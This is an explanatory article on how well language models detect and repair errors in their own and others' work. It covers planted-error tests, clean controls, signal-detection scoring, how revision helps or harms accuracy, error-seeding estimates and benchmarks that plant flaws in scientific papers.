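# Can language models find and repair their own errors? Planted-error tests, false alarms and what they measure

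## What a self-check is and how planted errors test it

A self-check is when a language model, or a system built on one, judges its own work, such as a mathematical solution, a piece of code or a drafted report, usually before a person reads it. Its value depends on how often it catches real mistakes and how often it flags or changes correct work. To measure how often it catches mistakes, a tester can plant known errors in a piece of work without telling the checker where they are, then count how many it finds.

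*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of training models as checkers, gives an example of a check that goes wrong. The problem asks how many triples of whole numbers a, b, c from 1 to 5 make the product (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The correct count is 48, because exactly one of the three sums must be even and that sum must not be a multiple of 4. This leaves 30 triples with two odd numbers and 18 with two even ones. The solution under review gave 54. The checking model first objected that the solution counted only triples in which all three sums are odd. No such triples exist, because the three sums add up to an even number. The model then did its own count, multiplied 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, also got 54, and ended its comment by calling the answer correct. Yet its formal verdict was "incorrect". A program that reads only the verdict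 would send the solution back, while a solver that follows the comment would keep the wrong answer.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

Checking one's work involves three jobs: detecting that something is wrong, locating the fault and repairing it. A model can do one of them and fail at another. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a birthday party, needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, and pays $2 a bag. The model first subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, so it discounted for absence twice and got nine bags and $18. When the researchers told it to review the answer and find problems, it got the correct answer of 12 bags and $24. The model had detected and repaired the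 error but located it in the wrong place. It identified the mistake as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which comes straight from the problem, when the actual mistake was subtracting the absentees.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defines detection, localisation and correction as separate tasks. A model receives a problem P and produces a solution S, which consists of steps s₁ to sₙ and a final answer A. The right answer is A*. Detection takes P and S and returns a verdict, correct or incorrect. Localisation takes a wrong solution and returns k, the number of the first wrong step. Correction takes P and S, with or without k, and returns a new solution whose answer equals A*. A solution counts as wrong only if A differs from A*, so one that reaches the right answer through a faulty step counts as correct. Correction doesn't require detection,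 because a model that solves the problem afresh may reach A* without flagging its old solution. Li suspects that some models repair errors in this accidental way.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find a mistake, then gave them its true location and tested the repair separately. The distinction between finding and repairing errors is older than language models. In *The psychology of computer programming*, the computer scientist Weinberg (1971) described the stages by which people debug, in a passage reproduced in Stanford University's course slides *Debugging*. The first stage is "a general feeling that something is out of place", the second is the ability to change one's point of view, and the third is the move from the general to the particular.

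A scheme for scoring checks can suit one purpose but hide differences that matter for another. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classifies the checking steps inside a model's long reasoning. A step counts as a successful repair only if it exposes a real error in an earlier result and corrects it. Every other checking step gets a single label, whether it confirmed a correct result, reaffirmed a wrong one or introduced a new error. That is reasonable for a study of superfluous checking, but a study of how good the checker is needs to separate sound confirmations from misses (faulty items that the checker accepts).

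An error is hidden when nothing outside the work points to it. A crash, a failed test or a user's complaint reveals that there is an error and often helps locate it. There is no such signal for Christina's $18, which is an ordinary sum to spend on gift bags, and the arithmetic in every line is right. A checker can find the error only by rereading the problem.

### What the checker can see

Whether an error stays hidden therefore depends on what the checker, or the procedure around it, can consult. At the lowest level of answer access, the model has only the task, its own work and what it learned in training. Huang and colleagues named this kind of revision intrinsic self-correction, and they studied it because high-quality outside feedback is often unavailable in practice.

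At the next level, the model can use a calculator, search the web, or run a program or a set of tests. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the early literature, treats such external tools and knowledge as a separate source of feedback. A failing test exposes a hidden error. A passing test is weaker evidence, especially if the model wrote it, because it covers only the cases its writer thought to include.

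The top level is an answer key, or a signal derived from one, such as the result of tests that the model can't see. The key need not appear in the prompt. Huang and colleagues re-ran earlier experiments in which the procedure compared each answer with the key and stopped revising as soon as the two matched. Under that rule the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, so revision can't lower the score. On a question with five options, a reviser that picks at random among the four it has not yet tried will fix a quarter of its wrong answers in one round and keep all the right ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the key and let the model decide when to stop, revision lowered scores instead of raising them. Kamoi and colleagues class self-correction that uses the key as unrealistic because anyone who already has the right answer has little need for a model to find it.

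Giving models the answer can still be legitimate when a test measures something other than self-checking. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) deliberately gives models the reference solution and asks them to locate the error in a student's wrong one. This isolates the ability to locate errors, but it doesn't measure how well the same models would check their own work without a reference solution.

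A check can also introduce information that the first attempt lacked, even if it doesn't reveal the answer. In one experiment that Huang and colleagues re-examined, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 listed concepts, but the first instruction did not make clear that all of them had to appear. The feedback prompt then told the model to look for missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first instruction, the self-check no longer helped. More generally, Kamoi and colleagues hold that a fair test starts from the best first answer that the available information allows. If a system can search the web only while it checks, an improvement may be due to the search.

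### Planted errors, natural errors and clean controls

A natural error is one the model makes itself while doing the task. A planted error is one a tester adds, usually by altering a step in a correct piece of work and recording where. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls these on-policy and off-policy errors respectively, using terms from reinforcement learning. For one dataset, Tsui had GPT-4.1 insert reasoning errors into solutions of school mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Flash confirm that each error carried through to a wrong final answer. This matters because if one line of a solution says 13 and the next continues with 12, a checker can spot the mismatch without understanding either line.

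A tester who plants an error knows that it exists, chooses its kind and difficulty, and can place the identical error in two settings. In Tsui's simplest items, the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears in the user's message in one version and in the model's own turn in the other, and everything else stays the same. If a model corrects the statement in the user's message but not in its own turn, the reason cannot be ignorance of arithmetic. A tester can't draw that inference from natural errors, because a model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may have overlooked it or may never have known better.

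Despite this control, results from planted errors may not apply to natural ones. A tester may plant errors that the model would never make, or that are easier to see than the ones it does make. When a model checks its own natural error, the misreading that caused the error may still affect the check. The distinction between natural and planted errors is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Tsui's most realistic dataset consists of solutions in which other language models made genuine mistakes. Those errors are natural for the models that wrote them and planted for the model that has to continue the solutions.

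Neither kind shows how a checker handles correct work, so a test also needs clean controls, which are pieces of work that the tester knows to be right, mixed in among the faulty ones. Li's detection test runs only on wrong solutions, so it can't record false alarms, which are objections to correct work, and a checker that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues reproduce a second exchange that contains a false alarm. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at $5 for four, spends $75 in thirty days. After the same instruction to review the answer and find problems, the model reported a mistake in that calculation.

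### What the checker knows about the test

Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried a neutral instruction, which told the model to assume that its answer could be right or wrong. In a blind test, the checker isn't told whether the work contains errors, how many there are or where they are. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a single prompt to test both whether the model detects an error and where it places it. The steps of the solution are numbered, and the model must give the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if the reasoning is correct.

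Hiding who wrote the work is another kind of blinding, which many otherwise blind tests lack. The prompt with the numbered steps refers to "your reasoning chain", which attributes the work to the model. Li's study includes both conditions, apparently unintentionally. Its detection prompt presents "this solution to a math problem" and names no author, while its correction prompt refers to "your previous solution". Its detection and repair rates therefore come from prompts that differ in both the task and how they describe the author. Tsui deliberately varies the apparent author, but moving an error from the user's message to the model's turn also changes its position in the conversation, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role.

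People are thought to be worse at checking their own work for two reasons, motive and misunderstanding. Weinberg argued that programmers who see a program as an extension of themselves will try to prove it correct and will overlook errors "monstrous to another eye", a phrase the software researcher Alex Groce quotes in his review of Weinberg's book. *The Art of Software Testing*, Purdue University's course notes on Glenford Myers's book of the same name, warns that programmers who misread a specification will probably carry the same misreading into the tests of their own code. Hiding the author's name could remove a bias caused by motive, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding, because a model that misread the problem once can misread it again no matter who appears to have written the solution.

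### Bebugging

Weinberg also proposed bebugging, the method that planted-error tests of language models now use. He imagined a system that would put random errors into a program, record what and where they were, and hide this record from the programmer. The share of planted errors that the programmer found would then be used to estimate the share of unknown errors found. Weinberg wanted to use bebugging mainly to counter overconfidence and to train and evaluate programmers. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used it to estimate how many errors remain in a program, which works only if planted and natural errors are about equally easy to find.

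Planted errors have a precedent in air-defence radar, where operators watched their screens for very rare events for eight hours at a time. The system showed them artificial targets, partly to keep them alert and partly to measure their performance. This practice addressed a weakness discovered in the Second World War, when, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) recounts, British airborne observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines on their screens as a patrol went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect in the laboratory with a simulated display. Detection fell by about 10 percent within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers counted false alarms along with correct detections and found that observers could often still tell a signal from noise as well as before, but had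 become less ready to report one.

Research on watchkeeping also shows that observers detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and that people who have trained with frequent signals keep part of that advantage when signals become rare. A test with planted errors in half the items may therefore overestimate how well a human checker will later do when only one item in a hundred is faulty. A language model that is given each item in a fresh conversation does not carry over such a habit, but a prompt that mentions errors, or a run of faulty examples in the same conversation, might have a similar effect.

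Weinberg's design was only partly blind, because his programmers would know that the program contained errors and that they had not put them there. He counted both as advantages, since they made the search worthwhile and took the programmer's pride out of it. But the design would make people seem better at checking their own work than they are, because it removes the reluctance that he blamed for overlooked errors. He also conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft.

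Research on self-checks in language models consists of four kinds of study. Planted-error studies test whether a checker finds a known kind of fault, and whether its success changes with the wording of the request, the position of the fault or the apparent author. Studies of natural errors test whether a model finds and repairs mistakes it made itself. Studies with clean controls measure how often a checker objects to correct work. Studies of unattended agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with no outside verdict along the way, examine whether the agents check their results and whether they act on what they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line. Its annotators are instructed to find the agent's first complete attempt at the task, even if it is wrong, label only the checking that comes after it,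 and ignore the final benchmark score. The benchmark's official grader separately determines whether the solution was correct.

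## How to score a checker: detection, false alarms, calibration and repair

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It then checks all its answers and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The results fall into four groups.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 (detections) | 80 (misses) | 200 |
| Correct | 80 (false alarms) | 720 (sound acceptances) | 800 |

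The detection rate is 120 out of 200, and the false-alarm rate is 80 out of 800. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common errors are. The share of flags that point to real errors does, and in the table it is 60%. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same checker would raise 6 correct flags and 99 false ones. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) reports this calculation for language models that check a colleague's medical-physics results, half of which contained a planted error. For the seven weaker of the 12 models, at most 9% of flags would be correct if 1% of real calculations were wrong.

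Research papers often call one of the two mistakes a "false positive", but not always the same one. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), a false positive is a correct item that the checker flags. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs and models that grade answers during training, it is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The review gives one grader, AceMath-7B-RM, a false-positive rate of 2.0% on a set with artificially corrupted answers. Under the other convention, that would mean the grader rarely rejects correct answers, but it rejects 39.2% of them. "False alarm" is also used in different ways. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) use it for a wrong answer that the model endorses. Below, "miss" and "false alarm" have the meanings shown in the table.

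The table also depends on the tester knowing which items are faulty. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) includes an audit of apparent false alarms that allows for four possibilities. The flagged step may be correct, it may be incomplete enough for a strict reader to object, or the evidence may not settle the matter. The step may also be defective, in which case the checker was right and the label was wrong.

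### Sensitivity and threshold

A checker can catch every error by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, so neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study perception, uses both rates to measure how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of item, separately from how readily the observer reports one of them.

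The theory assumes that each item gives the checker some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty items tend to give more than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The checker flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for recovering both quantities from the two rates:

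d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that share of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. For the checker in the table, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Its sensitivity d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves, is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations. Its threshold c, measured from the midpoint between the centres, is about 0.5. A positive c means that the checker tends not to flag, and this one misses 40% of faulty items while raising false alarms on only 10% of correct ones.

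If the checker flagged answers more readily, so that c fell to −0.5, it would detect 90% of errors and raise false alarms on 40% of correct answers. Its ability to tell faulty answers from correct ones would be unchanged, but it would score much better on a test with only faulty items and much worse on a test with only correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to models that review other systems' recommendations. It hypothesizes that a longer record of the steps behind a recommendation makes the reviewer readier to reject it, without necessarily reducing the reviewer's ability to tell good recommendations from bad.

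The sign of c depends on which kind of item counts as the signal. Kumaran and colleagues count an endorsed correct answer as a hit, so their negative c indicates a bias against reporting errors. Because z(1 − p) equals −z(p), swapping the two kinds of item reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

A value of c from one test also doesn't apply to another, because c depends on the items as well as the checker. Suppose a tester replaces the planted errors with subtler ones, and detection falls from 60% to 30% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The checker's threshold has not changed, but the curve for faulty items has moved closer to the curve for correct ones. This shifts the midpoint from which c is measured, and c rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Dong and colleagues raise this problem for tests of whether a model should take an action, and they built a set of questions with a fixed scale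 of evidence to avoid it. They also reversed some questions so that "No" meant "act", and found that the apparent reluctance to act of four of the 16 models they tested was mostly a preference for answering "No". A checker that must reply "correct" or "incorrect" could have a similar preference for one of those words.

The formulas break down at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. Such rates are common in small tests. Three of the models Nusrat tested caught a particular planted omission in all 20 worksheets that contained it. A common remedy is to add half an item to the count and a whole item to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21 and z becomes about 2. The resulting d′ depends partly on how many items the tester used.

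The assumption of equally wide curves can fail too. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the probabilities that four small models gave to their right and wrong answers. The ratio of the two spreads ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. When the spreads differ, d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes somewhat with the threshold, even if the underlying evidence stays the same. Detecting this requires several pairs of rates from the same checker, which a plain yes-or-no verdict can't provide.

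### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Researchers who want a single score often use accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. The checker in the table gets 840 of 1,000 verdicts right, or 84%, while a checker that accepted every answer would get 80%. If only 50 of the answers were wrong, the first checker would score 88.5% and the second would score 95%.

Youden's J avoids this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. It is 0 for any checker that flags faulty and correct items equally often, and 1 for a perfect one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct items accepted, or (1 + J)/2. The checker in the table has a J of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 75%, whatever the proportion of wrong answers. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend these measures for choosing a model to judge other models'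 outputs. They note that precision (the share of flags that are sound) and F1 (which combines precision with the detection rate) change with the proportion of faulty items and with which kind of item the researcher labels "positive". J is the same under either labelling. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to check agents' work, uses J multiplied by 100 as its main score, so a program that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

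Ranking checkers by J instead of by detection rate alone can reverse their order. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, a judge built on a Qwen model caught 87.1% of planted errors, while a judge built on a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 caught only 43.2%. But the Qwen judge also flagged 53.3% of the correct items, and the R1 judge flagged only 1.7%. The Qwen judge's J is therefore 0.34, lower than the R1 judge's 0.42.

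A J above zero doesn't prove that the checker checked the calculations. Nusrat's planted errors were mostly large, and a checker that did no calculation could catch 37% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. That gives a J of 0.32, which is a better baseline for that test than zero.

J also doesn't show how readily a checker flags an error. Dong and colleagues give an example from When2Call, a test of when a model should call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it should not have. On a batch of mostly correct work, a checker that behaved like Phi would raise many more false alarms than one that behaved like Gemma.

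### What revision gains and loses

Suppose the model revises every answer it flagged and leaves the rest alone. The repair rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of flagged right answers that become wrong. With a repair rate of 50% and a damage rate of 70%, the model in the first example repairs 60 of the 120 flagged wrong answers and spoils 56 of the 80 flagged right ones. This raises the number of right answers from 800 to 804.

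If a stronger model produces the answers, with only 50 wrong out of 1,000, and every rate stays the same, the checker flags 30 of the wrong answers and revision repairs 15. The checker also flags 95 of the 950 right answers, and revision spoils about 66 of them. Accuracy drops from 95% to about 90%.

In general, let N be the number of answers and e the share that are wrong. Let D be the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, R the repair rate and G the damage rate. If unflagged answers stay as they are, then

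change in the number of right answers = N × [e × D × R − (1 − e) × F × G]

Revision repairs a share D × R of all wrong answers and spoils a share F × G of all right ones. It helps only if the ratio of the first share to the second exceeds the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the example the shares are 30% and 7%, a ratio of 4.3. The same checker and reviser therefore help the weaker model, which gives 4 right answers for every wrong one, and harm the stronger model, which gives 19. The break-even accuracy is about 81%.

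Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition from the two overall shares, without separating flagging from revision. At 95% accuracy, revision that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers the score even if it repairs every wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls the share of wrong answers repaired the recovery rate and the share of right answers spoiled the harm rate, and counts both kinds of change for open models that revised their own answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus began with 1,220 right answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of the right ones, about 2.5%, so its score fell by four. Many of its reasoning traces ran into a length limit, so the result may not hold for unrestricted reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B began with 230 right answers on the same problems.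 Revision spoiled 44 of them, or 19%, but repaired 381 wrong ones. Its harm rate was nearly eight times that of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, yet its score rose by 25.5 percentage points.

On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models without extended reasoning. It lowered scores by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as one would expect if models had more right answers to spoil on the easy ones. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% changed because the model reported a problem that wasn't there.

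Totals before and after revision don't determine these flows. Reitich reworked a result of Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. The model may have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of its errors, or done anything in between. With the answer key, the procedure could not spoil a right answer, so the rise from 191 to 195 means it made exactly four repairs.

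The lesson about weak and strong models assumes that the rates stay fixed, but they may differ between real models. A stronger model may raise fewer false alarms, but the errors it makes may also be harder to detect. Reitich found that rates measured on one mixture of easy and hard arithmetic problems could mispredict the outcome on another. The rates also depend on what the reviser is given. In one of Reitich's programming experiments, the reviser broke 28 of 357 working programs when it was given only the task and the program, and 100 of them when it was also given material from a second model.

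Changing the threshold can sometimes stop a checker from doing harm. The table below keeps sensitivity at 1.5, as in the example, and varies only c. It assumes that the repair and damage rates stay at 50% and 70%, although they might change as the set of flagged answers changes.

| Threshold c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J | Net change per 1,000 answers at 80% accuracy | Net change per 1,000 answers at 95% accuracy |
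|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | −134 | −243 |
| 0 | 78% | 22% | 0.56 | −46 | −128 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | +4 | −51 |
| 1 | 41% | 4% | 0.37 | +19 | −15 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.3% | 0.11 | +9 | +1 |

At 80% accuracy, the threshold with the highest J loses 46 answers, while a checker that flags answers less readily, with a J of 0.37, gains 19. J gives the two rates equal weight, which suits a comparison of judges but not a decision about whether to revise work that is mostly right. At 95% accuracy, revision does harm until the checker misses nearly nine errors in ten, and by then it hardly does any good. The table also gives equal weight to repairing an answer and spoiling one. Zhang's formula for the value of revision includes a weight for cases where spoiling a right answer matters more, and a deduction for the extra computing.

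### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of giving a verdict, a model can report how confident it is in an answer, for instance 80%. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

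A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful for finding errors. Cacioli describes two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, because it is slightly underconfident about its right answers and greatly overconfident about its wrong ones. Yet rechecking the answers marked 60% would find every error.

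AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives its three right answers confidences of 80, 90 and 95, and its two wrong answers 70 and 85. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, only the pair of 80 and 85 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores 1.

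Any cut-off on confidence, such as flagging every answer below 85%, produces a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs for all possible cut-offs gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. If the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. Because AUROC covers every cut-off, it doesn't show which one a checker uses. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with the same AUROC can have very different thresholds and so need different remedies. AUROC also doesn't fully separate self-knowledge from skill at the task. In studies of people, it is unaffected by a general tendency to report high or low confidence, but it still changes with task performance (*The future of metacognition research*, 2024).

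Psychologists devised meta-d′ to deal with this dependence. It applies when an observer chooses between two options and then rates confidence in the choice, as when a checker calls a solution faulty and says it is 70% sure. Ordinary d′ is calculated from the verdicts, while meta-d′ is the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the same relation between confidence and correct verdicts. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) explains how to interpret the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. At 1, the confidence ratings capture all the information behind the verdicts. Below 1, some of that information is lost, and above 1, the ratings contain information that was not used in the verdicts. A checker with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.75 has an M-ratio of 0.5.

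Most questions that people ask language models don't have this form. A model that answers "Which river flows through Vienna?" hasn't chosen between two options, so there is no d′ to use in the ratio. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* originally applied the M-ratio to such questions. A later version of the paper withdrew it because both halves of the ratio came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced the result close to 1. The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing the model's confidence.

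Even where the M-ratio applies, it is imprecise. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) found that in people it still varies somewhat with task performance, and that the same person's score is not very repeatable with the usual number of trials. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compared it with other measures and found none clearly better.

Grading mistakes can distort results more than the choice of measure does. Cacioli's automatic grader often rejected right answers that came inside longer sentences. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the grader, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative of the four dropped to third place.

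### Estimating the errors that remain

Mills used bebugging, the planting of known errors, to estimate how many errors remain in a program. Suppose a tester does the same with a report, planting 20 errors, and a checker finds 15 of them (75%) along with 30 natural errors. If it also found 75% of the natural errors, the report had 30/0.75 = 40 of them, and 10 remain.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a technical report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, traces the method to counts of wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second sample. The share of tagged fish in the second catch estimates the share in the whole population. For errors, one multiplies the total found by the number planted, divides by the number of planted errors found, and subtracts the number planted. If a search finds 45 errors,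 including 15 of 20 planted ones, the estimate is 45 × 20/15 − 20 = 40 original errors. In a variant without planted errors, two people search the same program separately, and the errors the first person finds serve as the tagged fish.

Chance has a large effect on the estimate when the numbers are small. If the checker found 13 planted errors instead of 15, the estimate of natural errors still in the report would rise from 10 to 16, and if it found 17, the estimate would fall to 5. Planting more errors would reduce this problem.

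Planting more errors would not help if they are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Suppose the checker catches only 37.5% of natural errors, half its rate on planted ones. The 30 natural errors it found then imply a total of 80, so 50 remain instead of 10. The tester could not tell this from the results, because the counts of 15 and 30 are the same in both cases. The estimate of remaining errors will therefore be too low if the planted errors are easier to find, and too high if they are harder.

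The variant with two searchers avoids artificial errors but has other biases. The 1977 report notes that if the searchers use different techniques, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. If some errors are hard for everyone, both searchers will find the easy ones and the estimate will be too low. Two runs of the same language model would probably also give too low an estimate, because they are likely to overlook the same errors.

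*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind error seeding on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which supported the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, so matching planted errors to natural ones by type would not guarantee a match in difficulty. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a natural one. In this study, errors showed up when a program failed, but a language model that rereads its own solution has to notice them, so whether it finds planted and natural errors equally easily has to be measured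 separately.

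## Tests with errors planted in other people's papers

Many planted-error tests have a language model review a scientific paper that someone else wrote, so they measure how well the model detects errors when it has no work of its own to defend. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses 145 planted errors. In one, the introduction or abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times, while the results still give 2.25. In another, the words "significantly outperforms the baseline" are now followed by a p-value of 0.08, which isn't significant by the usual standard. In a third, a sentence that originally described separate training and test data now describes a single set used for both.

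### Making an error that counts

The tester needs to start with a sound document, because a model gets no credit for reporting a mistake that was already there instead of the planted one. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Peer review made serious mistakes in the originals less likely, though it couldn't rule them out. The papers had also first appeared online after January 2025, which reduced the chance that the models had memorised them in training.

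The alteration then has to invalidate a claim. Xi and colleagues had a model list the falsifiable claims in each paper and, for each one, rewrite one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The text had to stay coherent, and a reader had to be able to detect the flaw from the paper alone. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first picked sentences at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the surrounding paragraph to create a contradiction. Some of these contradictions undermined a paper's main claim, while others undermined a trivial implementation detail. The team then had a model map how the claims, evidence and methods in each paper support one another, and planted 1,164 contradictions at varying distances from the main claims. Review systems found a smaller share as the distance grew, so a detection rate depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses.

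For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) drew up 62 categories of error in experimental psychology and planted ten errors in each of ten published papers. The first version was far too easy for the models. Making good errors took several more attempts and often meant deleting text instead of changing it. The deletions included a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed and a sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

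Xi and colleagues made their test harder by filtering the planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote errors for all 623 papers, and a fresh copy of each model then screened the errors that model had written.

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing errors the model judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
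| After removing edits that matched no passage in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing errors the model could find | 1,560 | 632 |
| After removing papers that failed to compile | 1,287 | 468 |

Xi and colleagues kept one error per paper, for a total of 713, with 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. Because of the filter, a score on this set measures performance on errors that one model had already missed. The same checker would probably find a much larger share of the unfiltered errors. The filter also puts each of the two models at a disadvantage on its own errors, so the researchers left those results out of their ranking.

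Someone must also confirm that the surviving changes are errors. In samples of 59 from each model, human judges accepted 53 of the Gemini errors and 57 of the GPT-5 errors. Most of the rejected ones restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, audited 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors. If a planted change isn't an error, a checker that correctly ignores it is still scored as having missed one. Litvak spot-checked the 100 psychology errors but did not verify them all by hand.

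### What counts as finding it

In FLAWS, the model returns up to ten excerpts from the paper, with the most suspicious first. Limits on the number and length of excerpts stop it from highlighting everything. It gets credit if the wording of any excerpt is close enough to a passage affected by the error, or if a second model accepts the match. Xi and colleagues compared this procedure with 253 verdicts on which two human annotators agreed, and it differed from them in seven. But a model gets credit for pointing to the right passage even if its objection is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also require the explanation to identify the planted error, and they too use a model as the judge.

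Model graders can wrongly give or withhold credit. Teo and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 as a grader on reviews of unmodified papers, which had no planted error to find, and it correctly withheld credit 99.9% of the time. But when their own review system had found a contradiction, o3 gave credit in only 86.8% of cases, so the detection rates in their test are probably somewhat too low. Litvak replaced his first grading method because it was too crude, and he checked only a few of the final grader's decisions.

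### How many errors models find

GPT-5 did best of the five models that Xi and colleagues tested in late 2025. It found 9.0% of the errors with its first guess, 19.2% within three guesses and 39.1% within ten. Grok 4 almost matched it on the first guess, at 8.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, with 19.8% within ten guesses. Part of the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 arose because GPT-5 typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini four.

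Newer models score higher, but on other sets of errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, given a whole paper and a single prompt, caught 59.8% of planted errors. It caught 71.6% with OpenAIReview, an open-source program that gives the model one passage at a time along with a running summary of the paper. These errors had not been filtered to remove those a model could find, so the rise from 39.1% reflects better models and possibly an easier test, and doesn't show how many of the FLAWS errors a current model would find.

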